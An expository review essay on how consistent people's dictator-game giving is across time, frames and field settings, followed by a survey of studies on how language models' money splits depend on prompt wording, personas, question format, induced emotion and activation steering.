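Appropriateness ratings have the strongest support, mainly because Krupka and Weber measured the norm separately from the behaviour it was meant to explain. A good further test would be to ask people how acceptable it is to take a windfall, or money that the recipient earned, and use their answers to predict how many dictators in a new experiment will take each. If the ratings differed little but the behaviour differed a lot, as it did in List's laboratory, a single concern for what others find appropriate could not be the whole explanation.

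Krupka and Weber's weights also describe groups of people. An average weight of $2.80 per point could equally come from dictators who each care about norms to the same degree in every game or from dictators whose weights change from game to game but cancel out.

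## Are individual people consistent across situations and over time?

The average gift can fall by the same amount whether the most generous people stay the most generous or change places with the least generous.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess give $5, $3 and $1 in an ordinary dictator game. They then play a version in which they may also take money. The table shows two possible results, where −$1 means taking a dollar.

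| | First version | Second version, order kept | Second version, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $5 | $3 | −$1 |
| Sam | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Tess | $1 | −$1 | $3 |
| Average | $3 | $1 | $1 |

Either way, the average falls from $3 to $1. If the order stays the same, everyone gives $2 less and Ruth is still the most generous. If it reverses, Ruth takes a dollar and Tess becomes the most generous. Researchers could not tell these results apart by testing different people in each version, because the three amounts in the second version are the same in both cases.

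Rank-order stability is the extent to which people who give more than others in one situation also do so in another. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and around 0 if the first ranking does not predict the second. If gifts followed a bell curve, someone in the more generous half of a group in one situation would have a 56% chance of being in that half in another situation at a correlation of 0.2, a 65% chance at 0.45 and a 73% chance at 0.65. These percentages are only approximate because real gifts cluster at zero and at half the money.

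### The same game, years apart

Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, recruited 1,009 Americans through Mechanical Turk in 2015 and invited them back at increasingly long intervals until 2019. In five of the six waves, participants divided 100 points between themselves and a stranger in steps of ten. The correlation between people's gifts two years apart was 0.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.52 if about 450 people made both decisions, which is roughly how many completed another of the study's tasks two years apart.

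The same participants also set six sliders, each of which traded points for themselves against points for a stranger. Frei and colleagues combined the six answers into a score for "social value orientation", which was more stable than giving in the dictator game, with a correlation of 0.64 over two years and 0.58 over four. But the individual sliders had two-year correlations between 0.26 and 0.57, so a single dictator decision is about as stable as a single slider. The combined score is probably more stable mainly because random errors in the six answers tend to cancel out. Scores on a short personality questionnaire were even more stable, with nearly all correlations above 0.75.

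People were more consistent in whether they considered the other person at all than in how much they did. The average slider score moved slightly towards selfishness over the years, but participants mostly kept their places in the ranking. This pattern is closer to the first of the two results for Ruth, Sam and Tess.

*Mental health and socio-cognitive predictors of adherence to COVID-19 social distancing rules* reports a similar correlation of 0.47 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.55) for 284 adolescents in England who twice divided an imaginary £5 with a charity. Correlations can be much higher when people make many decisions and repeat them soon afterwards. *Personality predicts social preferences* (Brocklebank, 2011) reports a correlation of 0.84 for 67 people who played 12 games for real money twice, two weeks apart, although some may have remembered their earlier answers.

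Not every short experiment finds such stability. *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2012) reports that Brosig and colleagues (2007) ran dictator and public good games with the same people several times within a week. (In a public good game, each player can put money into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and shares among everyone.) Generosity declined towards zero, and only the selfish players behaved consistently. Some of the stability in other studies may therefore come from people who never give.

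Carlsson and colleagues suggest that repeating a game soon after the first time can make people look inconsistent. People may feel entitled to be selfish after being generous, or may want to make up for having been selfish. Either reaction lowers the correlation between their choices, so the researchers prefer long gaps between measurements.

### How much of a gift is lasting?

One simple model treats each gift as the sum of a lasting tendency T and a passing influence E, such as a mood or a misreading of the instructions. If the passing influences on two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two gifts is

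r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the experiments Flage pooled, the standard deviation was about $3 out of $10, which is a variance of 9. With a correlation of 0.45, about 4 of the 9 comes from lasting differences between people and about 5 from passing influences. People's lasting tendencies would then have a standard deviation of about $2, and one person's gifts would vary around her own average by slightly more than that.

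Suppose one person gives $4 on average and another gives $2. If each gives once, there is about a three-in-four chance that the first person gives more. A single gift is therefore weak evidence of who is more generous.

This calculation is rough because it combines a correlation from one group of people with a standard deviation from others. It also treats any change in a person's character during the two years as a passing influence. Carlsson and colleagues cite a 2009 twin study by David Cesarini and colleagues, whose best estimate was that genes explain about 20% of the variation in giving in modified dictator games. That is consistent with some lasting differences between people, but it doesn't measure their size.

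### When giving becomes cheaper or dearer

People's choices can also be consistent in that they all fit one ranking of the possible payoffs, even as the price of giving changes. Suppose a dictator has ten tokens. In one game, each token is worth $1 if she keeps it and $2 if she passes it on. She keeps eight, so she gets $8 and the recipient gets $4. In a second game, each token is worth $2 to her and $1 to the recipient. She keeps two, so she gets $4 and the recipient gets $8. These choices are inconsistent if she prefers more money for either person. In the first game she turned down $6 for herself and $8 for the recipient, which is better than the payoffs she chose in the second. In the second game she turned down $8 for herself and $6 for the recipient, which is better than the payoffs she chose in the first.

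No fixed ranking in which more money is better can produce both of these choices. In the first game she chose $8 and $4 when she could have had $4 and $8 with two tokens to spare. In the second she chose $4 and $8 when she could have had $8 and $4, again with two tokens to spare.

Such contradictions are rare. Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave 176 people a series of budgets like these, and about one in ten contradicted themselves. Most of the contradictions were tiny, so the researchers counted more than 98% of their subjects as consistent. Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits (2007) ran a harder test. They gave each of their 76 dictators 50 different budgets, and so many more chances to contradict themselves. Most still came close to full consistency, although their preferences differed widely and some kept everything.

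Dictators therefore don't choose at random, and much of the difference between them reflects different preferences. But each person made all the choices in one session, under one description and without a taking option. Someone could pass this test perfectly twice, a few days apart, with completely different preferences each time.

### Do generous dictators also cooperate?

A general tendency to be generous should also appear in other games. In Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues' *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?* (2013), the same people played two prisoner's dilemmas, a dictator game and two games about trust, all several months apart. Yamagishi and colleagues report strong consistency across the games, but according to a later summary of their results, the dictator game was the exception. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that people on Mechanical Turk who cooperated in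 a public good game also tended to give more in a dictator game. The correlations between their games were moderate.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had people in London play seven games in a single session for *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. Two thirds of the correlations between decisions in these games were statistically significant, and most of those were positive. A few were above 0.4. Playing the games one after another probably strengthened these correlations, because a person's mood and understanding of the experiment had little time to change.

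Other evidence suggests that people are less consistent. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, had people play each of three cooperation games several times, arguing that a single choice is too unreliable a measure. In another paper, Haesevoets describes people's consistency across different games of this kind as "rather low". Carlsson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Blanco and colleagues (2011), in which the same people played four games, including the dictator game. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion described the group's behaviour reasonably well, but individuals' behaviour considerably less well.

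### Six years and a bridge

Carlsson and colleagues' own evidence comes from a Vietnamese hamlet of about 200 households. In 2005, its council went door to door asking for money to build a bridge. By 2009 the bridge had badly decayed, and an aid organisation gave each household 400,000 dong (about $20) to keep or put towards a new one. In 2010, the council asked households for days of labour to connect the new bridge to the road. In 2011, Carlsson and colleagues ran a public good game unrelated to the bridge.

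Households that gave more in 2005 also tended to give more in 2009, with a correlation of 0.28 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.40), even though overall giving changed greatly. The average amount given per household rose from about 40,000 dong in 2005 to about 270,000 dong in 2009, when the money was a windfall, and the share of households giving nothing fell from 46% to 2%. Across all six pairs of events, the correlations among 196 households ranged from 0.14 to 0.37.

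The strongest correlation was between money in 2005 and labour in 2010. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that this correlation partly reflects a lasting sensitivity to social pressure, because both requests were public and drew on the household's own resources. The weakest correlation was between labour in 2010 and the game in 2011, and it disappeared once they adjusted for household characteristics. The correlation between money in 2005 and the game in 2011 was still 0.19 after the same adjustment.

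Carlsson and colleagues argue that even correlations this small are substantial. They imagine a population in which half the people never give to charity, the other half give 20% of the time, and each person's type is fixed. Overall, 10% of people give to any one charity, and 2% give to both of two charities (half of 20% × 20%). If giving to one charity were unrelated to giving to the other, 1% would give to both. The difference of 0.01, divided by the variance of 0.09, gives a correlation of only 0.11.

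The example shows that a low correlation is compatible with a fixed disposition, but it is not evidence that people have one. A disposition to give one time in five would also not help much in predicting what someone will do next. The Vietnamese results also come from households, whose members may have decided together, and concern a public good that benefited the givers. They are better evidence that some kind of generosity lasts than that giving in dictator games lasts.

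### Does the game predict giving outside the laboratory?

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had a research assistant meet participants as they left the laboratory on another day of the same week. Depending on the session, he asked them to help carry two boxes, lend him a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Only one of 48 correlations between game decisions and these behaviours was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

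Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so the study would usually have missed a true correlation of 0.2. But pooling the three requests for money gave about 180 people, and dictator-game giving still did not significantly predict donations. The published version (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) adds a meta-analysis of earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that this meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in games and behaviour in the field, and that 39.7% of the individual correlations were significant.

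Wang and Navarro-Martinez suspected that the standard game predicts poorly because it differs too much from real-world situations, so they made it progressively more like a charity collection. A few days after playing, each participant received €15 and then walked through a university square, where a woman was collecting for a charity. The games used €5 (€4.90 in the last one) and a different charity from the one in the square.

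| Recipient in the game | Source of the money | How people gave | Average gift | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Windfall | By computer | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| Charity | Windfall | By computer | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| Charity | Earned | By computer | €1.34 | about 0.58 |
| Charity | Earned | In person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

With about 100 people per game, the 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.39 for the standard game and 0.52 to 0.75 for the most realistic one. The largest improvement came when participants earned the money. People who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 to charity from a windfall, so the windfall seems to have hidden a difference between people that appeared when they earned the money. If so, earning the money changes which people give as well as how much they give on average.

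The improvement was also narrow. When participants received an email about volunteering a few weeks later, the more realistic games predicted their interest no better than the standard game did. By the last version, playing the game and giving to the collection were nearly the same act, a few days apart. The correlation of 0.65 is good evidence that people respond consistently to charity collectors, but much weaker evidence about whether they are generous in general.

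Combining many decisions can also improve prediction. In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), participants reported their helpful acts over 14 days and played three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. Averaging would have this effect if passing influences hide a lasting tendency, because those influences cancel out and the tendency remains. Since the helpful acts were self-reported, a stable habit of describing oneself as generous could also contribute.

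Economists also have not agreed on what the dictator game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, point out that researchers can dismiss a missing correlation by saying the game was never about that behaviour, and can justify almost any correlation with an analogy. They reviewed 52 papers from leading journals that used social preference games. These papers linked the dictator game to charity, health care, taxation and bargaining within couples, which are too different to expect one decision to predict them all.

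### A windfall in Las Vegas

Winking and Mizer (2013) tested what people do when they don't know they are in an experiment. According to Rob Kurzban's *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, the researchers sent two actors to a bus stop in Las Vegas. One stood nearby, talking on the phone. The other, claiming to be late for a ride to the airport, offered someone waiting alone $20 in casino chips, which are worth little outside the city. In a second version, the actor added that the person could split the chips with the man on the phone.

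None of the 60 people in these two versions gave away any chips. With a sample of that size, the true share of givers could be as high as about 6%, which is still far below the usual share in a laboratory. In a third version, people knew they were in a study, and some gave. Kurzban writes that, if the method is sound, all dictator-game giving comes from people knowing they are in an experiment. This is stronger than the claims in most accounts of experimenter demand. He also warns against reading too much into one study.

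Commenters on *Kurzban*, a Decision Science News post about the experiment, doubted the method. Guido Biele noted that a laboratory game explicitly introduces a second person who also came to take part. Rory Sutherland added that the people at the bus stop would have had to approach a stranger, hand over casino chips and explain why, which is embarrassing and might look suspicious. In the second version, the actor mentioned sharing, which partly addresses Biele's objection but not Sutherland's.

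About half the participants in Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiments gave their own money to the collector in the square, and they had no reason to think she was part of a study. So people do give outside experiments, at least when someone asks. We also can't use the Las Vegas result to judge whether some people are more generous than others, because everyone gave nothing.

### Does the order survive a change of frame or menu?

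To find out whether a take frame or a taking option changes which people are more generous than others, researchers would need to give the same people both versions and also repeat one of them. They could attribute a change to the frame itself only if people's gifts were less correlated between frames than within the same frame. For example, if gifts in a give frame and a take frame had a correlation of 0.45, and two gifts in the same frame did too, there would be no sign that the frame had changed who was more generous.

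There is little evidence on whether individual people are consistent. Flage's analysis uses only averages, even where the same people saw both frames. Moffatt and Zevallos come closer to the design needed, because each of their dictators completed several tasks of each kind. Cox and colleagues gave each child only one decision of each kind in the sticker game, so a child whose rank among the children changed between the two might also have changed rank if the same decision had been repeated.

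Experiments with different people in each version can still detect changes in how broad groups, such as men and women, rank in giving. But Chowdhury and colleagues' main result did not replicate, and the Danish study of the taking option found no significant differences between groups. So there is no good evidence that either change alters the ranking of such groups, though the ranking of individuals within them could still change.

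By the rough calculation above, lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of about $2 when there is $10 to divide. That is more than twice the average difference between give and take frames, and about the same as the fall in transfers when List let dictators take $1. Transfers fell by much more, over $7 on the same scale, when he let them take $5. A person's past gifts should therefore be a useful guide to her next one when only the wording changes, but a poor guide to the amount when she gains the option to take everything the other player has.

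## How much do language models' splits depend on the prompt?

In 2023 Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker published one of the first dictator-game studies with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model divided the money more evenly than people do. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Brookins and DeBacker's prompt told the model to act as an undergraduate so that its answers would be comparable with those of student subjects.

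Many later models also give more than people. Wang and colleagues had four models divide $100, and collected 100 valid answers from each. GPT-4o gave $50 every time. DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen model also gave more than people had in the same task, while a small Llama model's giving did not differ significantly from people's. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) found that most of eight GPT, Llama and Mistral models did not act purely selfishly. The larger GPT and Mistral models were less selfish than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama models were more selfish. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), none of the twelve small models tested came reliably within five percentage points of the human average of 28%.

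### Runs, wordings and situations

A model's split can change because of chance variation between runs, a new wording of the same instructions, or a real change in the situation, such as the recipient having earned the money. Only a change in the situation is a good reason to divide the money differently.

Suppose an experimenter writes ten versions of the same instructions and runs each one ten times on two models. For every version, model A gives $50 on five runs and $30 on the other five. Model B always gives $50 for five of the versions and always gives $30 for the rest. Both models give $50 fifty times and $30 fifty times, but the variation comes entirely from chance in model A and entirely from wording in model B.

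The two sets of answers also contain different amounts of information. Model A's 100 answers are 100 separate draws, so its average of $40 has a margin of error of about $2. Model B has in effect answered only ten times, once per version, so its margin of error is about $7.50 if the ten versions are representative of all the ways the task could be worded. An experimenter who overlooked this could mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the situation. The best way to avoid this mistake is to use the same ten wordings in both situations and compare the answers to each wording across the two.

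Wang and colleagues ran each prompt many times, so their results show roughly how much answers vary by chance alone. Across five decisions in four games, the standard deviation averaged 3% of the possible range for DeepSeek-V3 and 5% for GPT-4o, but 11% for the small Qwen model and 22% for the small Llama model. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain large changes in the two larger models' answers.

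### Ten neutral wordings

Einwiller and colleagues used the ten-by-ten design on eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. In the standard task, the models divided $10 under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, one at a time, using eight versions of each. The system prompts included an empty one, three very short ones, and the long ones written for the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

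Most models usually gave half, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. When models gave a different share, it was more often above half than below, although Qwen tended to keep more than the others did. The short system prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. The long system prompts from DeepSeek and Grok made several models more generous, but Claude's had no marked effect.

Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an even split under almost every prompt. But Einwiller and colleagues also list DeepSeek-V3 among the models that became more generous under DeepSeek's own system prompt, so the evidence of stability is stronger for Claude. Gemini was among the least stable models. It gave away a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people give a slightly smaller share. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

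A model might reasonably split ten bitcoins differently from ten dollars, because the bitcoins are worth far more. But "BTC" and "Bitcoin" mean the same thing, so no theory of fairness can justify a different split when only the name changes.

People also respond to wording. Students in the CESifo classroom experiment gave more when they thought their task was to distribute a sum than when they thought the money was their own. One of Einwiller and colleagues' templates combines these two ideas by telling the model that it has the money and must "distribute" it. If other wordings suggest one idea more strongly than the other, some of the variation in the models' splits could be a response to ownership.

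Some of the variation may also come from how the experimenters recorded the answers. Each model wrote a free-form answer, and the same model then converted it into an amount kept and an amount given. A model that swapped the two amounts would record a selfish split as a generous one. The models were also small or already dated when the paper appeared in November 2025, so stronger models may not show the same instability.

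### Advising a player or being one

In a Federal Reserve working paper, *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found much larger shifts. They tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their game, Player A offers Player B a proportion of a pot of money. If B accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything.

The prompt had three versions. One told the model that it was Player A, another had it divide the pot with the user, who referred to an offer "to me", and the third had it help Player A decide. The table shows the approximate share offered in each version, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients for prompts that did not ask for an explanation.

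| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as A, with B as recipient | Playing, with the user as recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
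| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout offered almost nothing as an adviser but nearly half as a player. However, the adviser's prompt also included a reminder that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, which makes zero the right offer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of advising from the effect of being given a selfish goal. The results for OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 may be stranger, since these models recommended giving away about half despite the reminder. Either the goal had little effect on their recommendations or they misread the rules.

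Llama 4 Maverick was most generous when the user was the recipient, as might be expected given that developers train chatbots to please their users. But both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered Player B.

#### A recipient who can say no

Unlike in a standard dictator game, the recipient here can reject the offer. But rejecting it only makes Player A richer, so a selfish Player A still has no reason to offer anything. Unfortunately, the instructions closely resemble those of an ultimatum game.

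Some of the models' explanations suggest this confusion. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted", and added that the offer maximised its own share. In this game, acceptance costs Player A money. Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing and wrote that it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", which is also reasoning from the ultimatum game. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but these make it risky to read an offer of 40 or 45% as fairness, because a selfish proposer in an ultimatum game should offer about that much.

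Cook and colleagues checked the models' understanding with a "pie game" in which Player B chooses which of the two shares to take. A selfish Player A should then divide the pot equally, and all the models they tested in this game offered about half. Most of them also offered about half in the dictator game, so their pie-game offers are weak evidence that they understood the rules. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the dictator game but half in the pie game, which shows that it responded to the difference between the games.

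### The dictator game as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues then retold the game as different stories with the same payoffs, a technique they call prompt masking. In one story, a currency trader holds a position worth $201,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives 1 − p of the value and the buyer gains the rest. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells the position for its full market value.

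Both Llama 4 models now recommended a discount of zero, and OLMo 2's answers fell close to zero. Phi 4's answers did not simply fall to zero, but the estimates are too uncertain to say where they settled. In a milder version, the user has yen left over from a trip to Japan and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount. OLMo 2 recommended a discount of about 39% in this version, Phi 4 Reasoning 16%, Phi 4 Reasoning Plus 13% and Phi 4 53%. Asking OLMo 2 to explain its answer lowered its discount from 39% to about 17%, a bigger change than switching from advising Player A to advising the owner of the yen.

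Part of the fall towards zero may come from the switch from playing to advising, rather than from currency. The trading story ends with the question of what "the trader" should choose, so the model is advising someone again. Llama 4 Scout already offered about 1% when it advised Player A, so for that model the switch may explain the whole fall.

Cook and colleagues suggest that the stories work by increasing social distance, which makes people less generous in experiments, and by leading the models away from what they learned about dictator games from academic papers. Their own results count against the social-distance explanation. When the buyer of the yen was the user's best friend instead of an acquaintance, the recommended discount changed by no more than about two percentage points in any of the five models they report.

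Another explanation is that trades have their own norms. A trader who gives an institution a discount for no reason is doing the job badly, and few people would call the full market price unfair. On this view, the models responded to a real change in the situation, even though the amounts of money were equivalent. Gemma 3's answers fit this explanation well. The model offered nothing in the dictator game or the currency stories, but 12 or 13% when the story concerned a landlord who could reduce a tenant's rent. Small rent reductions are ordinary, so a model that follows the customs of each setting would produce this pattern.

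Krupka and Weber's method could test the idea. Researchers would ask people how acceptable it is to offer no discount in each story and see whether the ratings predict the models' answers. They would also need people to play the currency version, because people might well offer nothing too.

### Do models dislike inequality more than people do?

Cook and colleagues estimated the models' aversion to unequal outcomes by adding a random term to Fehr and Schmidt's formula. For eight of the nine models with estimates, the guilt weight (the dislike of having more than the other player) was between about 1.5 and 3.7, and the envy weight (the dislike of having less) was between 1.1 and 2.3. They put the human values at roughly 0.4 for guilt and 0.5 for envy. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, with a guilt weight of about 0.2. Gemma 3 always offered zero, so they could not estimate its weights.

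These numbers are very odd if taken literally, because a player who is ahead and has a guilt weight above 1 would rather destroy a dollar than keep it. An even split is not evidence of such an extreme preference.

The estimates come out this large because the data can't determine their size. In the formula, the chance that a model offers a proportion p is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where v(p) is the utility of the offer and λ is the size of the random term. With β as the guilt weight and α as the envy weight, utility rises at a rate of 2β − 1 as the offer approaches half, and falls at a rate of 1 + 2α beyond it. The predicted choices depend only on two ratios,

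(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ

and two ratios cannot determine three unknowns. For Phi 4, the published estimates convert to β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31. But β = 0.99, α = 0.66 and λ = 0.16 predict the same choices, apart from rounding.

The data show that the guilt weight is above one half for models that usually offer an even split, since below that level the formula favours keeping everything. The human value is about 0.4. So the models split more evenly than people, as the raw offers already showed, but these choices don't support the claim that the models' aversion to inequality is several times stronger.

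Cook and colleagues also call the models' preferences consistent because the size of the pot made no meaningful difference to their answers. But the models had to answer with a proportion between 0 and 1, so a model that wrote 0.5 every time would pass this test without using the pot size at all.

### The format of the question

Language models' answers can change even when a new prompt adds no information about the game. Wang and colleagues replaced an open question with a list of 21 evenly spaced options, such as $0, $5 and $10. Answers changed by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision that they tested. This count doesn't show how large the changes were. With the open question, GPT-4o had given exactly $50 in all 100 of its dictator games, so a handful of different answers would have been enough for a significant result.

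They also told the models to act as particular kinds of people. These personas made a difference in 100 of 280 comparisons, and occupations had an effect more often (48%) than age, sex, education or ethnicity (26%). A persona is an instruction, unlike a list of options, so a model that answered identically as a child and as a mathematician might not be following the instruction.

Wang and colleagues' other experiment shows that a model can be consistent under one prompt without having one fixed preference. Each model divided 100 points between itself and a stranger 25 times, at different prices of giving, much as Andreoni and Miller's subjects had. The choices were scored for consistency, with 1 meaning that all 25 fit a single ranking of the payoffs. When the questions came one at a time, the four models averaged between 0.97 and 1.00. Personas did not significantly change these scores,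 though they often changed what the models chose in the games. A high score is easy to get, since a model that gives away half the points at every price scores 1.

When all 25 questions came in a single prompt, the small Llama model's average fell from 0.97 to 0.76 and the small Qwen model's from 0.99 to 0.89, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 0.99. The format affected how well the weaker models could do the task, which is separate from how generous they were.

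Cook and colleagues found that where a persona appears in the prompt can matter as much as its content. They used 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset as personas and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. Differences between the personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and at most 6% in any other model's. Moving a persona between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 18 percentage points and the other models' by at most 3.

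Bin Tareaf made the most systematic attempt to separate the effects of a prompt's form from those of its content, though in games other than the dictator game. Changes that only presented the same information differently, such as listing the available actions in another order, significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the experiment's design, such as adding a selfish persona or moral language, did so in 56 of 111. The models were therefore mostly sensitive to things that might reasonably matter, although the design changes also included lowering the temperature, which gives the model no information about the game. Changes in form had significant effects less often, but these could be large. Reversing the order of two actions lowered one Qwen model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

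### Sadness, and a push from inside

People in a sad mood tend to divide money more fairly, according to research cited by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) in *Sparks of Rationality*. Tak and colleagues tested for this effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they induced sadness, the model reliably gave more in a one-shot dictator game. Einwiller and colleagues cite an earlier study by Mikhail Mozikov and others, which also found that emotional cues affect models' choices in dictator and ultimatum games.

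Tak and colleagues induced emotions in models either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by altering the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in a direction associated with that emotion. Across all their tasks, prompts had strong, often extreme effects. A model told to feel even mild fear never gambled. Altering the activations produced smaller and less reliable changes, but they looked more like those in people.

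The model's reasoning suggests why prompts have such a large effect. In one example, the model reasons that it should gamble, writes that "the user wants me to show fear", and declines. In a human experiment, this would be a clear case of experimenter demand. Sadness may affect giving in the same way, because a model can infer from the prompt what a sad person is supposed to do. It would then be following an instruction, as it would if the prompt called it "generous" or "selfish", the one-word change used in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*.

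Cook and colleagues changed activations too. They wrote pairs of currency-trading prompts that differed by only a few words, with one describing a "rationally optimizing agent" and the other a "fair and equitable agent". The difference between the two prompts' activations gave them a control vector, a direction in which to push the model. They added this vector at various strengths at each step of the model's processing and had the model play the ordinary dictator game.

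Steering the models towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and steering them towards fairness moved offers towards half. Gemma 3 moved towards an even split only at extreme steering strengths. A vector made from one story also worked in another, which suggests that the models represent the contrast between fairness and self-interest similarly in both. However, the vector may not isolate a preference. The experimenters built it from the words "fair" and "rational", so adding it may have much the same effect as writing those words in the prompt.

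### Are newer models steadier?

None of these dictator-game experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other games, and it is mixed.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time with the first description and 68.8% of the time with the other. Each model answered each version 20 times, so chance cannot explain the gap. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) put a suggested answer in the prompt of two social dilemmas. Models followed the suggestion much more when it was worded like an instruction than when it was worded like a permission, and the wording mattered more than which model was answering.

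*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), by contrast, reports that the choice of model made more difference than the type of prompt in a game where two players take turns to take money or pass. In the version where passing to the end gives each player half, GPT-5.1 always passed. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the money from its third decision onwards.

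These two results don't necessarily conflict, because whether prompts or models account for more of the variation depends on which ones the experimenters compare. The model will matter more in an experiment that tests very different models with two mild rewordings, while the prompt will matter more in one that tests similar models with a forceful rewording.

Researchers who use newer models already allow for the prompt's effect. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several other models whether they would give or keep, after adjusting the wording separately for each model until it gave on some runs and kept on others. This is a sensible way to measure what else changes the decision, since a model that always gives can't give more often. But a model's starting rate of giving then depends partly on the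 wording the experimenters chose for it.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the random variation in models' choices. They studied three recent open-weight models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, under 24 personas with different priorities. Their formula assigns each model weights on its own money, the other player's money, inequality and the environment, and assumes that the model usually favours options that score higher on those weights but sometimes chooses at random. To help separate the weights from the randomness, they used 100 scenarios in each game and ran each scenario ten times.

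The models also took fifteen preference tests, including dictator-style divisions of money. The weights estimated from these tests did not consistently predict the models' choices in three social dilemmas. Weights and error rates estimated in one dilemma did have some predictive value in the others. The formula also already allows for random variation, so such variation is unlikely to be the only reason the tests predicted poorly. The dilemmas also required a model to plan ahead and respond to a partner, which dividing a sum of money does not.

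## Do language models react to taking options and prior wealth as people do?

A model whose split changes with the wording might still react to a taking option as people do. The closest test is in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, where Ma (2024) adapted the Danish experiment by Cappelen and colleagues. Ma ran GPT-4o and nine open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families 10,000 times each. A later revision added a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, as a check.

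In each trial the model played an American with a random age, sex, income, occupation and Myers-Briggs personality type. Both players held the same sum, between $10 and $100, and the model, as dictator, provisionally received an extra amount equal to that sum. In the give version it could transfer any part of the extra money. In the take version it could also take any or all of the recipient's money. Ma describes the difference between the versions as framing, although the take version adds a taking option.

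The taking option significantly lowered the average transfer in eight of the eleven models. It had no significant effect in the two Gemma models or the smallest Phi model. For GPT-4o, the taking option and the prospect of meeting the recipient afterwards were the only factors in the experiment that worked as they do in people. With thousands of trials per model, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, so the effect was not necessarily large in all eight models.

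### What a lower average leaves open

Suppose a model plays ten times with $10 to share. When it can only give, it gives $5 in six runs and nothing in four, an average of $3. With a taking option, the average falls to $1. The model could still be giving $5 in six runs but taking $5 in the other four, in which case no gift has disappeared and a fixed ranking of the possible splits can explain the change. It could also be giving $5 in two runs and doing nothing in eight, in which case four gifts have disappeared although the model never takes anything. List found this second pattern in people, as many of his dictators stopped giving without starting to take.

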